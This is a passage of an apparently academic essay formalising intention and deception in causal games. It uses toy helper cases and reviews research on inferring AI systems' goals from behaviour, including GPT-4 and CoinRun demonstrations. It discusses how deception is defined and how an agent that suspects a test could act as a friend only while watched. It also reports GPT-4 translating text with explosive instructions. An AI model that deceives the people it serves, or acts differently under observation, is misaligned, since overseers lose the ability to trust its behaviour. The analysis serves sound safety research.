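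*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) offers a precedent for treating the other party as part of the environment. It formalises the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows when it and its developers understand the world differently, a problem that Foxabbott and colleagues had earlier hoped their diagrams would help with. The paper uses single-agent diagrams, in which the developers' judgement appears only as the feedback that the system receives. This is reasonable when the feedback rule is fixed before the system acts, just as we fix Ben's response before testing Ana.

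The combination also needs equations and settings for the intention test, but the diagrams give only the probability of recovery with and without the medicine. Ana's probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 fit the types we have been using, where the medicine cures the patient with probability 0.6 and never harms them. They fit equally well if the patient has a 0.7 probability of being cured by the medicine, 0.2 of recovering with or without it, and 0.1 of being harmed by it. Ana intends Ben's recovery in both versions, but the probability that she intentionally causes it by hiding the dose is 0.6 in the first and 0.7 in the second.

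If Ana is unsure which game she is in, we can add a background variable for Ben's state of mind. Suppose $r$ is 0.75, so she offers openly and expects 6.5. We need to fix his recovery only in the settings where he shares her figures and the medicine would cure him, which have a total probability of 0.45. Doing nothing is then worth 3 + 4.5 = 7.5, more than the 6.5 she expects from offering. So by offering, she intentionally causes his recovery only if he accepts and the medicine works, which seems right.

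The test depends on what Ana would do if the recovery were guaranteed, but Ben's policy comes from a recursion in which he knows of no guarantee. If he did know, he would have no reason to refuse. Whether he knows doesn't change the verdicts here, because doing nothing is worth 9 however he would have responded to an offer. It could matter if Ana also cared whether he accepted.

### Where the construction strains

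#### Several decisions

Ana might offer the medicine openly and hide it only if Ben refuses. This plan is worth 8 to her if he accepts and 9 − 1 − 3 = 5 if he refuses, so its expected value is $5+3r$. It beats hiding the dose straight away when $r$ is above one third. The recursion can handle the two decisions, but the intention test has to treat the whole plan as a single choice, as it did with the week of doses. The test therefore shows what she intended by the plan, but not what she intended when she hid the dose after he refused.

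#### Chains of belief with no bottom

Now suppose Ben is suspicious. Ana brings him tea every evening, and drinking it is worth 0.1 to him, on a scale where his recovery is worth 1. By his figures, plain tea gives him 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7, tea with the medicine gives him 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, and leaving the cup gives him 0.6. He therefore drinks the tea if he thinks it is plain and leaves it if he thinks it contains the medicine. If he leaves it, hiding the medicine is worth 3 − 3 = 0 to Ana, and she does better by doing nothing.

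Suppose they know each other's figures. If the Ben whom Ana imagines expects plain tea, he will drink it, so she doses it. If he foresees this, he will leave the cup, so she brings plain tea. If he foresees that as well, he will drink it, so she doses it again. Her choice changes with every step we add to the chain. The verdict changes too, because she intends his recovery when she doses the tea but not when she brings plain tea, even though her wishes and her view of the medicine stay the same. The recursion gives a definite answer for any depth we pick, but the story does not determine which depth to pick.

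With an endless chain, the only equilibrium is for both to act at random. Ana doses the tea one evening in four, and Ben drinks it half the time. Dosing the tea and doing nothing are then both worth 3 to her. Doing nothing is therefore already as good as her policy without fixing anything, so by this test she intends nothing when we compare the two, even on the evenings when she stirs in the medicine to cure him. The same happens whenever someone mixes two options in equilibrium and we compare the mixture with one of them, because people mix only options that they value equally.

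#### Observations that nobody expected

Foxabbott and colleagues require agents to be "open-minded": for every observation an agent could face, he must give positive probability to at least one game that contains it. But a game can contain an offer even if Ana's policy in it is never to make one. If Ben is certain that she won't offer the medicine and she does, his expected utility given the offer is undefined, because calculating it involves dividing by zero. This matters only if his opinion of the medicine depends on why she is offering it, in which case we have to specify separately what he would conclude. *Unintended Consequences* describes a single decision-maker's beliefs about causal equations by a conditional probability system, which specifies what she would believe after any event, including one she had thought impossible. The same device might work here.

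Even when the observation has positive probability, the formula for $\pi_i^*$ needs a correction, because it weights each game by the probability the agent gave it before observing anything. Suppose Ben thinks it equally likely that Ana has studied the medicine and that she hasn't. If she has, it gives him a 0.9 chance of recovery and she offers it with probability 0.9. If she hasn't, it gives him no chance and she offers it with probability 0.1. Without the medicine, his chance of recovery is 0.6. When she offers it, the printed formula values taking it at 0.45, so he refuses. But her offer is good evidence that she has studied the medicine. Taking the offer into account raises the probability that she has to 0.9 and the value of taking the medicine to 0.81, so he accepts. A helper who uses the uncorrected formula to predict Ben's choice may hide medicine that he would have accepted.

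### Other ways to describe differing beliefs

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) also give agents beliefs about one another, but much simpler ones. Their "belief model" lists which variables an agent takes to be other agents' choices and what utilities it thinks those agents have. They use it to define "first-mover" reasoning, in which an agent chooses as if the others will see its choice and respond.

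In one example, two agents with the same utility each choose 0 or 1. Each gets 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and nothing if their choices differ. Both choosing 0 is stable under ordinary best responses, because neither gains by switching alone. If both reason as first movers and are right about each other's utility, both choose 1, as a single agent in charge of both choices would.

That is enough for two people who agree on how the world works and need to coordinate, but not for Ana and Ben, who want the same thing and disagree about how to get it. Ana's belief model could correctly represent Ben as wanting to recover. But the model has only one set of causal equations, so if those equations use her figures, she would predict that he takes the medicine. To predict that he refuses it, she would again have to attribute to him a dislike of medicine that he doesn't have.

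Other causal games allow uncertainty about the causal model itself. Gonzalez-Soto, Sucar and Escalante (2019), in *Causal Games and Causal Nash Equilibrium*, study players who don't know the model that turns their actions into consequences, and treat this as a Harsanyi-style game. Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova (2025), in *Graphical Models for Decision-Making*, refine the idea by giving each player private beliefs about which causal graph is correct, as well as beliefs about the other players' beliefs. In their example, an attacker is certain of one graph and a defender thinks two graphs are equally likely.

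Vonk and colleagues' model comes closer to what we need for judging helpers, but it excludes causal paths between different players' decisions, so Ben couldn't respond to Ana's offer. Their equilibrium condition, as printed, also has each player choose separately for every graph. The player's belief in a graph then only multiplies the value of every option by the same number, so it can't affect the choice unless that number is zero. They presumably meant the player to average over the graphs.

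Two causal-game papers from 2026 can represent people who lack information, but not people like Ana and Ben, who each have a full set of probabilities that conflicts with the other's. *Sequential Causal Games* (Maiti and Bareinboim, 2026) uses one structural model for all players, who don't know its hidden variables and can choose whether to follow their instincts. *Equilibrium Causal Games* (2026) describes who knows what, but uses only one probability distribution for the background variables.

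An older formalism allows for people who don't always act on their own best judgement. *Networks of Influence Diagrams* (Gal and Pfeffer, 2014) connects several diagrams, each of which is one agent's model of the situation and may refer to models of the other agents. It separates what an agent should do by its own judgement from what others expect it to do. In the paper's baseball example, one manager thinks there is a 0.7 probability that the other will follow the experts' advice and a 0.3 probability that she will work out her best response. Suppose Ana similarly believes that Ben shares her figures but has a 0.7 probability of refusing any medicine out of habit. Offering is then worth 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 2 = 3.8 to her, so she hides the dose. She still intends his recovery, but she is now getting round a habit rather than overruling his considered opinion, as she did before. Foxabbott and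 colleagues' diagrams can represent the habit too, because any subjective game may give an agent a fixed policy instead of beliefs. Ana would then give probability 0.7 to a game in which Ben's refusal is fixed.

To judge a helper's intention, we may not need everyone's point of view. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises multi-agent influence diagrams for assuming common knowledge, which it says greatly restricts the intentions they can represent. It points to interactive influence diagrams, which take the perspective of one agent trying to infer another's beliefs. We then judge Ana's intention using only her own beliefs, including her beliefs about Ben's, though his actual beliefs determine whether her plan works. Her intention can still be hard to compute when she has to model him modelling her. *A Computable Game-Theoretic Framework for Multi-Agent Theory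 of Mind* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses approximate solutions and agents of limited rationality to keep such recursive reasoning computable.

None of these formalisms explains why Ana and Ben disagree or predicts whether they will keep disagreeing. Economists have studied agents who use the wrong causal graph but fit it correctly to the data they see. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) reviews this work, including a case in which players overlook what other people's actions reveal. For example, a used-car buyer ignores that the seller knows more about the car. Ben would be making the same mistake if he assumed he could learn nothing about the medicine from Ana's offer. If he only has a probability wrong, he should correct it once he has seen enough patients take the medicine. But if his graph is wrong, he can go on using it however much data he sees,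 because he fits all the data to it. Ana may then have to choose between offering and hiding the medicine every time he falls ill.

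## Inferring the intention from behaviour

So far we have specified Ana's beliefs and utilities ourselves. Someone watching a real helper can see what she does, but not the beliefs and utilities behind it. He can still change her circumstances and see how she responds. If Ana puts the medicine back when she hears that a hospital guarantees Ben's recovery, his recovery was presumably her reason for getting it out. Ward and colleagues turn this idea into a second definition of intention, which does not refer to beliefs or utilities.

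### Watching for a change of policy

A policy oracle $\Gamma$ describes the agent by mapping each possible intervention in a model $\mathcal{M}$ to the policy the agent would then follow. $\Gamma(\mathcal{M})$ is the policy Ana follows when nobody intervenes, and $\Gamma(\mathcal{M}_{R\leftarrow 1})$ is the policy she follows when she knows in advance that Ben will recover. The model needs no utility variables. It represents the world as it is, or as the observer believes it to be, rather than as Ana believes it to be.

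Let $\pi=\Gamma(\mathcal{M})$ be the agent's actual policy. The agent behaviourally intends the outcomes of the variables $\mathbf{O}$ in setting $t$ if there is a minimal set of variables $\mathbf{Y}$ containing $\mathbf{O}$, with minimal sets of settings $\mathbf{W}$ that include $t$ for each variable in $\mathbf{O}$, such that

$$\Gamma(\mathcal{M})\;\neq\;\Gamma\big(\mathcal{M}_{\mathbf{Y}_{\pi|\mathbf{W}}}\big).$$

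This definition requires that the agent change its policy when we fix the outcomes to what that policy would have produced. It replaces the earlier definition's comparison of expected utilities with an observed change in policy. The definition covers many systems, including a thermostat that switches the boiler off when someone lights a fire. Ward and colleagues accept this, and say that the definition is more appropriate the better we can model the system as maximising some utility.

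A theorem makes the connection exact. Call a policy oracle robustly optimal if, under every intervention, the policy it gives maximises the agent's expected utility. Behavioural intention then coincides with intentionally causing an outcome, provided that

1. the agent's policy oracle is robustly optimal, and
2. the agent follows $\pi$ instead of an alternative $\hat\pi$ only if $\pi$ has strictly higher expected utility.

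The proof uses the fact that fixing the outcomes at the values they would have under $\pi$ does not change what $\pi$ is worth. Suppose the agent switches to $\hat\pi$ when we fix the outcomes, although $\hat\pi$ is then worth less than $\pi$ was originally. The agent has then switched to a worse policy, which contradicts the first premise. Now suppose that $\hat\pi$ is worth at least as much as $\pi$ once we fix the outcomes. If it is worth more, an optimal agent must drop $\pi$. If the two are worth the same, the agent drops $\pi$ by the second premise.

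We can't apply the second premise to every pair of policies, because an agent with two equally good policies could then follow neither. In their proof, Ward and colleagues treat $\hat\pi$ as a baseline from which the agent departs only to gain something. For Ana the natural baseline is waiting. The premise matters when help is free, because giving and waiting are then equally good once the recovery is fixed. Without the premise, Ana might carry on giving out of habit, and an observer would miss an intention she has.

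The observer also chooses the reference set when he decides which options to leave open. Recall the version in which Ana walks to a distant pharmacy because she will see a friend on the way. If the cupboard is unlocked, she still walks when he guarantees Ben's recovery, but takes the medicine from the cupboard when he guarantees the meeting by sending the friend to her house. He might conclude from this that only the meeting mattered. If he locks the cupboard first, she walks when he guarantees either result alone and stays at home when he guarantees both, so each was part of her reason for walking instead of waiting.

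### The mistaken enemy

Vera resembles Cora, who gave Ben the medicine to keep him ill, except that Vera is wrongly certain that the medicine will keep him ill and that he will recover without it. In fact, it will cure him, and he won't recover without it. Vera values his not recovering at 10, and giving the dose lowers her utility by 1.

In her own model, giving is worth 10 − 1 = 9 and waiting is worth 0, so she gives. If we hold his illness fixed, waiting is worth 10, which is more than 9. By the definition that uses her beliefs, she intends him to stay ill.

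An observer with the true model sees her give Ben a medicine that cures. To find out whether she intends the cure, he guarantees Ben's recovery and tells her so. Giving the medicine is now worth −1 to her and waiting is worth 0, so she stops giving it. Because fixing the recovery changed her policy, she intended Ben to recover, according to the behavioural definition applied in the true model.

Vera's case doesn't contradict the theorem, because she doesn't meet its first premise. In the true model, giving is worth −1 to her and waiting is worth 10, so a robustly optimal agent with her wishes would have waited. Ward and colleagues say that inferring intentions in this way assumes that the observer and agent share a representation of the environment. Vera's case shows that the inference can be badly wrong when they don't. The observer can't tell that the assumption is false, because a friend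 who knows what the medicine does would have behaved in exactly the same way.

Changing what the helper believes about the medicine distinguishes the two. The table compares Vera with a friend who values Ben's recovery at 10 and with a woman who values only his mother's approval, at 4, and gets it by giving the dose. The numbers are the values of giving the dose and of waiting, as the helper judges them.

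| What the helper believes | Friend | Vera | Approval-seeker |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she believed at first | gives (9, 0) | gives (9, 0) | gives (3, 0) |
| Ben will recover whatever she does | stops (9, 10) | stops (−1, 0) | gives (3, 0) |
| Ben will stay ill whatever she does | stops (−1, 0) | stops (9, 10) | gives (3, 0) |
| Only the medicine will cure him | gives (9, 0) | stops (−1, 10) | gives (3, 0) |
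| Only the medicine will keep him ill | stops (−1, 10) | gives (9, 0) | gives (3, 0) |

Guaranteeing an outcome shows that a helper cares how things turn out for Ben, but not which outcome she wants. We can find that out by convincing her that the medicine cures. Vera then puts it back in the cupboard, which shows that she doesn't want Ben cured and that she must not have believed the medicine would cure him when she took it out.

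The behavioural definition does not cover this probe, because a policy oracle responds to changes in the world and telling Vera the truth about the medicine does not change the world. To stay within the definition, the observer could swap the medicine for one that really does keep Ben ill and announce the swap. The friend would then stop, while Vera would carry on, but most observers would be unwilling to run a test that could harm Ben.

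The probe works only if the helper is convinced. Suppose Vera assigns probability $c$ to the observer's claim that the medicine cures and $1-c$ to her original view. Giving the medicine is worth $10(1-c)-1$ to her and waiting is worth $10c$, so she gives it as long as $c$ is below 0.45. At $c=0.4$, for example, she still gives the medicine and looks like a friend. The observer can guard against this by trying both messages on separate occasions. If she gives the medicine whatever he tells her, she either wants something else or doesn't believe him, and he shouldn't count her as a friend. Even the right pattern of responses isn't proof, because a helper who suspects a test may act as a friend would only while someone is watching.

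### Early demonstrations on AI systems

Ward and colleagues apply the behavioural definition to two kinds of machine-learning system. The first is an agent trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, avoids obstacles and collects a coin. In the standard levels the coin is always at the far right. When researchers in earlier experiments placed the coin directly in front of an agent trained on those levels, it ignored the coin and ran on to the end. Ward and colleagues conclude that getting the coin was not by itself a sufficient reason for this agent's policy. A CoinRun agent trained with coins in many places stopped running to the end when the coin was in front of it, so they conclude that it did intend to get the coin.

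The researchers didn't check whether the coin belongs to some larger minimal set, a check they call infeasible in practice. Saying they guaranteed the coin is also a stretch, because they moved it to where the agent could easily get it, which is closer to making help easy than to making it unnecessary. Still, an agent isn't trying to collect coins if it passes one at its feet, and it probably is if it goes wherever the coin is.

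The other system is GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. Ward and colleagues intervene by adding a sentence to the prompt, and they count a reply with a different meaning as a change of policy. A user says he thinks he is having a heart attack and asks whether to chew an aspirin. GPT-4 tells him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When he adds that an ambulance is already on its way, GPT-4 tells him to chew one if he isn't allergic. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended him to seek medical help.

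This demonstration is the closest to our question because the user is a recipient. The result fits a system whose goal is his survival, but it fits equally well a system whose only goal is to give answers that its trainers would rate highly. With either goal, advising him to call an ambulance is pointless once one is coming. The test shows that the system intended a step towards his benefit, but it does not show whether his benefit was the goal.

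In another demonstration, Ward and colleagues instruct GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It hints at a long yellow fruit, stops when the user mentions bananas, and continues when he mentions apples. They then tell it that the user will say "banana" only after saying "monkey". It writes out a plan to get him to say "monkey" first, and moves on to "banana" once he has. Intermediate steps therefore correctly show up as intended. These cases are easier to interpret than the heart attack case because the experimenters set the goal.

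In the last demonstration, the user asks GPT-4 for an English translation of a French text that contains instructions for making the explosive C-4, and GPT-4 provides it. When he adds that he already knows how to make C-4, GPT-4 refuses. Read literally, the definition wrongly implies that GPT-4 intended him to learn how to make C-4, because it stopped helping once he had that knowledge.

Ward and colleagues offer two interpretations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the text was about until the user mentioned C-4. If so, it was like Louis, who didn't know that the pedestrian was his uncle, and it taught the user to make explosives unintentionally. Or it may have understood all along, and the word "C-4" may have changed how it weighed being helpful against being harmless. In that case it may have taught the user intentionally.

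Either way, the added sentence both guaranteed the outcome and named the explosive. A control prompt could separate the two by naming C-4 while saying that the user doesn't know how to make it. If GPT-4 refused that too, its refusal after the added sentence would be no evidence that it wanted the user to know. One could choose between the two interpretations by asking GPT-4 in a new conversation what the French text describes.

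All the language-model tests also depend on the system believing the added sentence. A user who says that an ambulance is coming may be lying, and GPT-4 can't check. If a system treats the sentence as part of a test, its reply shows how it behaves in tests. As with Vera, an unchanged reply may mean that the system doesn't care about the outcome or that it doesn't believe the claim.

It may also mean that the system isn't able to adapt. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* describes a 2025 method by Tom Everitt and colleagues for telling inability from unwillingness in language models. They measure the system's abilities separately, work out the best it could do on a task with those abilities, and compare this with what it actually does. A similar check would help in inferring intention, because a helper who doesn't understand a guarantee can't respond to it.

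### Recovering the helper's own model

If we could find out what Vera believes about the medicine, we could run the earlier definition in her model and get the right answer. Halpern and Piermont (2024), in *Subjective Causality*, show how choices can reveal a causal model. They consider someone who ranks all possible interventions, including conditional ones such as "if he has a fever, give the medicine, otherwise do nothing". The central device is an indifference. If Vera thinks that giving the medicine will leave Ben ill, she is indifferent between

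$$\text{do}[G\leftarrow 1]\quad\text{and}\quad\text{do}[G\leftarrow 1,\;R\leftarrow 0],$$

because making sure that he stays ill adds nothing to what she already expects. The friend is indifferent between giving the medicine and giving it while making sure that he recovers. So we can learn what each believes the medicine does by asking which guarantees would be superfluous.

Halpern and Piermont prove that five axioms hold exactly when the ranking comes from maximising expected utility in some causal model. One is a cancellation condition used elsewhere in decision theory. The others require that she is certain of the equations, that every intervention has a definite result, that setting a variable to the value it already has changes nothing, and that causal effects never form a cycle. She can still be uncertain about background facts, such as Ben's type.

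The causal model is unique if, for every intervention and every other variable, only one value of that variable passes the indifference test. More than one value can pass when she doesn't care about the variable. If she is indifferent to whether the medicine makes Ben nauseous, then adding "and make sure he is nauseous" or "and make sure he isn't" is superfluous either way, and her choices can't show which she expects. This doesn't affect the intentions in question, since she can't intend what makes no difference to her utility. But it is an obstacle to inferring Ashton's oblique intent, which depends on how likely she thought a side effect was, whether or not she cared about it.

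Her choices don't reveal her probabilities and utilities separately, either. If we halved the probability she gives to one type of patient, doubled the utility of every outcome for patients of that type, and rescaled the probabilities to add up to one, she would still rank every intervention the same way. The tests of intention use only the products of probabilities and utilities, so their results wouldn't change.

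The greater difficulty is practical, because nobody can observe Vera choosing whether to make Ben recover by decree, or acting on a hidden fact about his type. We would have to ask her, and she would have reason to lie if she were an enemy.

#### Models that capable agents must have

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that if an agent makes optimal decisions under a large enough range of changes to its environment, we can reconstruct the causal model of that environment from its decisions. For small departures from optimal decisions, the reconstructed model is approximate, with errors that grow in proportion to the departure. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already had some treatment. If she keeps making good decisions without retraining, she must know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases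 produce the symptoms.

The reconstruction works by finding the point at which the agent switches decisions. Suppose Ana gets a reward of 1 for correctly predicting whether Ben's fever will break, and it breaks with probability 0.7. Someone tells her that with probability $1-q$ he will give Ben something that certainly keeps the fever up. Her expected reward is then $0.7q$ if she predicts that it will break and $0.3q+(1-q)$ if she predicts that it won't. The two are equal when $q=5/7$. An observer who knows her reward and sees her switch at $q=5/7$ can solve for the original probability of 0.7. The numbers come from a worked example in Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*.

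The original theorem doesn't apply to Vera giving Ben medicine, because it assumes that the observer knows the agent's utility function and that the agent's decision doesn't affect the part of the world that matters to her. Predicting a fever satisfies the second assumption, but giving medicine doesn't. The workshop paper *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) drops the second assumption, but its algorithm still assumes that the agent's utility function and the direct effects of her decision are known. Vera's observer doesn't know whether she wants Ben well or ill, or what she thinks a dose does.

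These theorems also fit Vera's case poorly for a more basic reason. They recover the true model of the environment, because only an agent with a correct model could do so well in it. Vera's model is wrong, and her poor results by her own standards are a sign of that.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, come closer to what we need. They study agents that accept goals from outside, including goals with many steps, and they recover the agent's model by setting it either-or goals. The action it takes first shows which alternative it expects to be easier to achieve. Let $P$ be the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and $\hat P$ the estimate. If the agent can pursue goals of up to $n$ steps, and its chance of success is never less than $1-\delta$ times the best possible, then

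$$|\hat P-P|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

With $P=0.6$, goals of 101 steps and $\delta=0.1$, the estimate is within about 0.07 of the true value. In experiments with a random environment of 20 states, the recovered models had low average error even though the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. But an observer can learn nothing about the size of any one of these probabilities from agents that pursue only immediate results.

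This theorem is also about the true environment, but Richens, Abel and colleagues point out that if we assume the agent acts almost optimally according to its own model, the same procedure recovers that model instead. In Vera's case, we ask her to get Ben well. If she cooperates, she leaves the medicine in the cupboard, which tells us what she thinks it does. Once we know her beliefs, we can infer from her original choice that she wanted him ill.

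That depends on her adopting the goal, as an obedient assistant will. An enemy told to cure Ben may instead give him what she thinks is poison. The theorem also assumes that the agent can observe everything relevant and that every state can be reached from every other, which rules out irreversible results such as a patient's death.

#### What ordinary behaviour leaves open

Watching an agent without intervening is not enough, even when it has no false beliefs about its options. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that knows exactly how well two treatments work. Two causal models of the treatments agree on everything anyone could observe. In both, treatment A succeeds for 60 per cent of patients and treatment B for 40 per cent. But the models differ if patients also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a set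 level. In one model, A then succeeds for 80 per cent and B for 20 per cent, while in the other, A succeeds for 40 per cent and B for 80 per cent. The AI will choose A if it uses the first model and B if it uses the second, and its past choices don't show which one it uses.

Testing for intention requires knowing what an agent would do if some variable were fixed from outside, so a record of past behaviour can't generally replace an experiment that fixes it. Bellot and colleagues also prove that behaviour alone can't reveal how much harm an AI thinks it is doing. Ana's case shows why, since her estimates of recovery with and without the medicine don't settle whether she thinks the medicine ever harms anyone.

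### Does the answer depend on the observer?

One might object that there is no fact about an agent's intention to infer. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* argues that a measurement of an agent's goals shows only how well a formal model fits the system, not a property of the system itself. Its running example is a mouse that heads for a piece of cheese. The mouse might want this cheese or any cheese, now or later, to eat or to keep from a rival. Each possibility adds a condition to the goal, and the mouse's path fits many of them equally well. If every route leads to the same result, even random movement counts as optimal.

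This is partly right, and the definitions of intention already allow for it. The modeller picks the variables and the reference set, and we have seen that changing either can change the verdict. If the model has no variable for whether Ben is well by Monday, no test can show whether Ana cares about that. Observers can always draw a finer distinction than the last one they tested.

But although the observer chooses which distinctions to ask about, many of the answers don't depend on the observer, because the helper responds to a given distinction in the same way whoever is looking. This holds even in Vera's case, which seems to favour the objection because an observer who uses the true model and one who uses hers attribute opposite intentions to the same act. The two observers also make different predictions about what she will do when she learns that the medicine cures, and only one prediction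 comes true. Similarly, if Ana stops when someone guarantees that Ben will be well by Tuesday, then Monday wasn't essential to her.

The paper also reports an experiment as evidence against looking for goals inside a system. Up to 1,000 small neural networks were each trained on one of two tasks, and classifiers were then trained to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This shows that networks with the same goal can have very different weights. But it is weak evidence that goals leave no readable trace, because researchers who look for such traces usually examine a network's activity while it runs, not its raw weights.

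Instead of attributing intentions to agents, the paper proposes running them in realistic simulations and recording their behaviour. This is a good way to find harmful behaviour. But it wouldn't distinguish Vera from a friend unless the simulation changed what they believe about the medicine, and anyone who adds that change is already testing a hypothesis about what they want. The paper also allows for keeping measures of goal-directedness as practical tools, provided their users state the assumptions behind them.

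### Helpers that may have no model

The definition based on beliefs can't apply to a system that has none. Many reinforcement-learning agents are "model-free", meaning that they learn by trial and error which action to take in each situation, then look it up without predicting its effects. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) argues that such agents can still have intentions. People act intentionally out of habit, without deliberating each time, and criminal law doesn't require planning either. On one legal definition, someone intends a result if she wants it, believes that her action might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. The paper suggests that an agent's reward can serve as the want, and that the experience that made the action more likely can serve as the belief.

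Ashton and Franklin admit that calling this a belief may be a stretch, because the agent can't say or predict what its action will do. They conclude that we can call the agent intentional only when we consider it together with the environment that trained it. Suppose a nursing robot was trained on a ward where the medicine cures, and was rewarded for each recovery. If someone moves it to a ward where the medicine harms, it will keep giving doses. On their view, it still gives them in order to cure, as a person with outdated beliefs would, because the training ward stands in for the subjective model.

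The behavioural test may give a different result. If nobody guaranteed a recovery during training, the robot has no entry for that situation and may keep giving the medicine after the guarantee. The observer would see no change and find no intention to cure. But the robot may have failed to respond either because it never aimed at recovery or because it doesn't recognise the guarantee.

CoinRun gives a reason not to infer an agent's intention from its reward. The agent was rewarded for collecting coins, but when the coin was moved, it ran past it as if it wanted to reach the end of the level. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so nothing in the agent's experience favoured one goal over the other. A robot rewarded for patients' recoveries could likewise have learned to aim at something that accompanied them, such as an empty bed. Its training record narrows down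 the possible goals, but distinguishing between those that remain requires a test that separates them, such as moving the coin or emptying the bed without curing the patient.

The label "model-free" also describes only how an agent was built, and such an agent may still learn a model of its environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues prove that an agent that reliably achieves many different long-term goals has such a model implicit in its policy, even if nobody designed one. They don't prove that the agent uses this model when it decides what to do. An agent that is trained for a single task or pursues only immediate results need not have such a model, and for these agents Ashton and Franklin's proposal to judge the agent together with its training is more useful.

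## Checking whether the help involves deception

Ana intends Ben's recovery even when she hides the medicine in his drink, but she may also be deceiving him. We can check this separately, because deception is also defined in causal games, using the same notion of intention.

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, start from a philosophical definition, on which to deceive someone is to intentionally cause a false belief that one does not hold oneself. They then define belief by behaviour. An agent believes a proposition $\phi$ if

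1. it acts as though it had observed that $\phi$ is true, and
2. it would have acted differently if it had observed that $\phi$ is false.

An agent $S$ deceives an agent $T$ about $\phi$ if

1. $S$ intentionally causes $T$'s decision,
2. $T$ believes $\phi$, and $\phi$ is false, and
3. $S$ does not believe $\phi$.

"Intentionally causes" has roughly the sense that Ward and colleagues later made precise: if $T$'s decision were guaranteed, some alternative would suit $S$ at least as well. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, give nearly the same definitions and explain that belief here means acceptance, or acting as though one were certain. A man who is 90 per cent sure a bridge is safe, but crosses it as he would if he were certain, counts as believing it is safe. They acknowledge that a measure with degrees of belief might be more precise.

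### The war game

Both papers use a game in which a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1. Only the signaller knows its type. It defends or retreats, and its opponent sees this and decides whether to attack. The opponent gets 1 for attacking a weak signaller or leaving a strong one alone, and otherwise 0. The signaller gets 2 if the opponent doesn't attack. It also gets 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

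Suppose the opponent attacks only a signaller that retreats. The table shows what the signaller gets.

| Signaller's policy | If strong | If weak | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defend | 3 | 2 | 2.9 |
| Honest (defend if strong, retreat if weak) | 3 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Honest, with no attack guaranteed | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |

The signaller therefore always defends, so the opponent learns nothing from seeing it defend. But leaving the signaller alone is right nine times out of ten, so neither agent can gain by changing its own policy.

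When the signaller is weak, it deceives its opponent about the proposition "the signaller is strong". It intentionally causes the opponent to hold back, because the honest policy would be worth 3.0 if the opponent were certain to hold back anyway. The opponent believes the proposition, since it would also have held back if it had observed a strong signaller, and would have attacked if it had observed a weak one. The signaller doesn't believe the proposition, because it defends whether or not it is strong. (At this step Sahbane and colleagues write that the signaller does not believe it is *weak*. That is a slip, since the third condition concerns the same proposition as the second.)

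The signaller can see its own type, but by this definition it has no belief about it. "Does not believe $\phi$" therefore covers both an agent that acts on the knowledge that $\phi$ is false and one whose behaviour doesn't depend on $\phi$. The opponent knows the odds and the signaller's policy, and it puts the chance of a strong signaller at 0.9 both before and after the signal, so it isn't fooled in the everyday sense. The signaller deceives it by withholding the information that an honest retreat would have revealed.

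### The secret dose

Let $\phi$ be "the drink contains no medicine". The test of belief depends on what Ana would do if she observed $\phi$, so $\phi$ must be true or false before she acts. We therefore judge the decision she makes as she hands Ben the cup, with the medicine already in it. She can tell him about it or say nothing.

Given his utilities, Ben would drink plain tea and leave tea with medicine in it. He drinks, so he believes $\phi$, which is false. Ana would hand him the cup in the same way if it held plain tea, so her behaviour doesn't respond to $\phi$ and she doesn't believe it. As before, she gets 6 if he drinks the medicine and 0 if he leaves the cup, which he will do if she tells him about it. If he were certain to drink, telling him would give her 6 as well, the same as dosing him secretly. A tie is enough under the definition, so she intentionally causes him to drink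 and therefore deceives him.

She also intends to bring about his recovery by saying nothing, because telling him would again be worth 6 if he were as likely to recover as after a secret dose. Passing one test therefore gives no information about whether an agent passes the other.

We can detect the deception only if we compare her silence with an honest alternative. Suppose we compare the secret dose with bringing plain tea. Ben would drink that too, so guaranteeing that he drinks leaves the value of plain tea to Ana at 3. On this comparison she doesn't intentionally cause him to drink, so she doesn't count as deceiving him. The test for benefit worked well with doing nothing as the alternative, but a judge who uses the same reference set for both tests can miss the deception.

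Fixing Ben's decision separately for each type of patient also causes a problem. If we guarantee that he drinks only when the medicine would cure him, telling him is already worth 6 to Ana. The other types then drop out of the minimal set, and she counts as deceiving Ben only if the medicine would cure him. That can't be right, since she keeps the same secret from every type of patient. Sahbane and colleagues avoid the problem in the war game by fixing the opponent's whole policy at once.

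Inferring belief from behaviour can also make us miss a deception. Suppose Ben shares Ana's figures, and she hides the dose because she wrongly expects him to refuse it. He would have drunk the tea either way, so his behaviour doesn't respond to $\phi$. By the definition, he has no belief about it and she hasn't deceived him, although he could reasonably complain that she had. Including more of his decisions in the model might fix this. If he would have skipped his usual sleeping pill had he known about the medicine, taking the pill shows that he believed the tea was plain. We would still have to check that Ana intentionally caused one of his decisions.

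### Deceiving and meaning well

All four combinations of the two verdicts are possible.

| | Intends his recovery | Doesn't intend his recovery |
|---|---|---|
| **Deceives him about the drink** | Ana hides the dose, expecting it to cure him | Cora hides the dose, expecting it to keep him ill |
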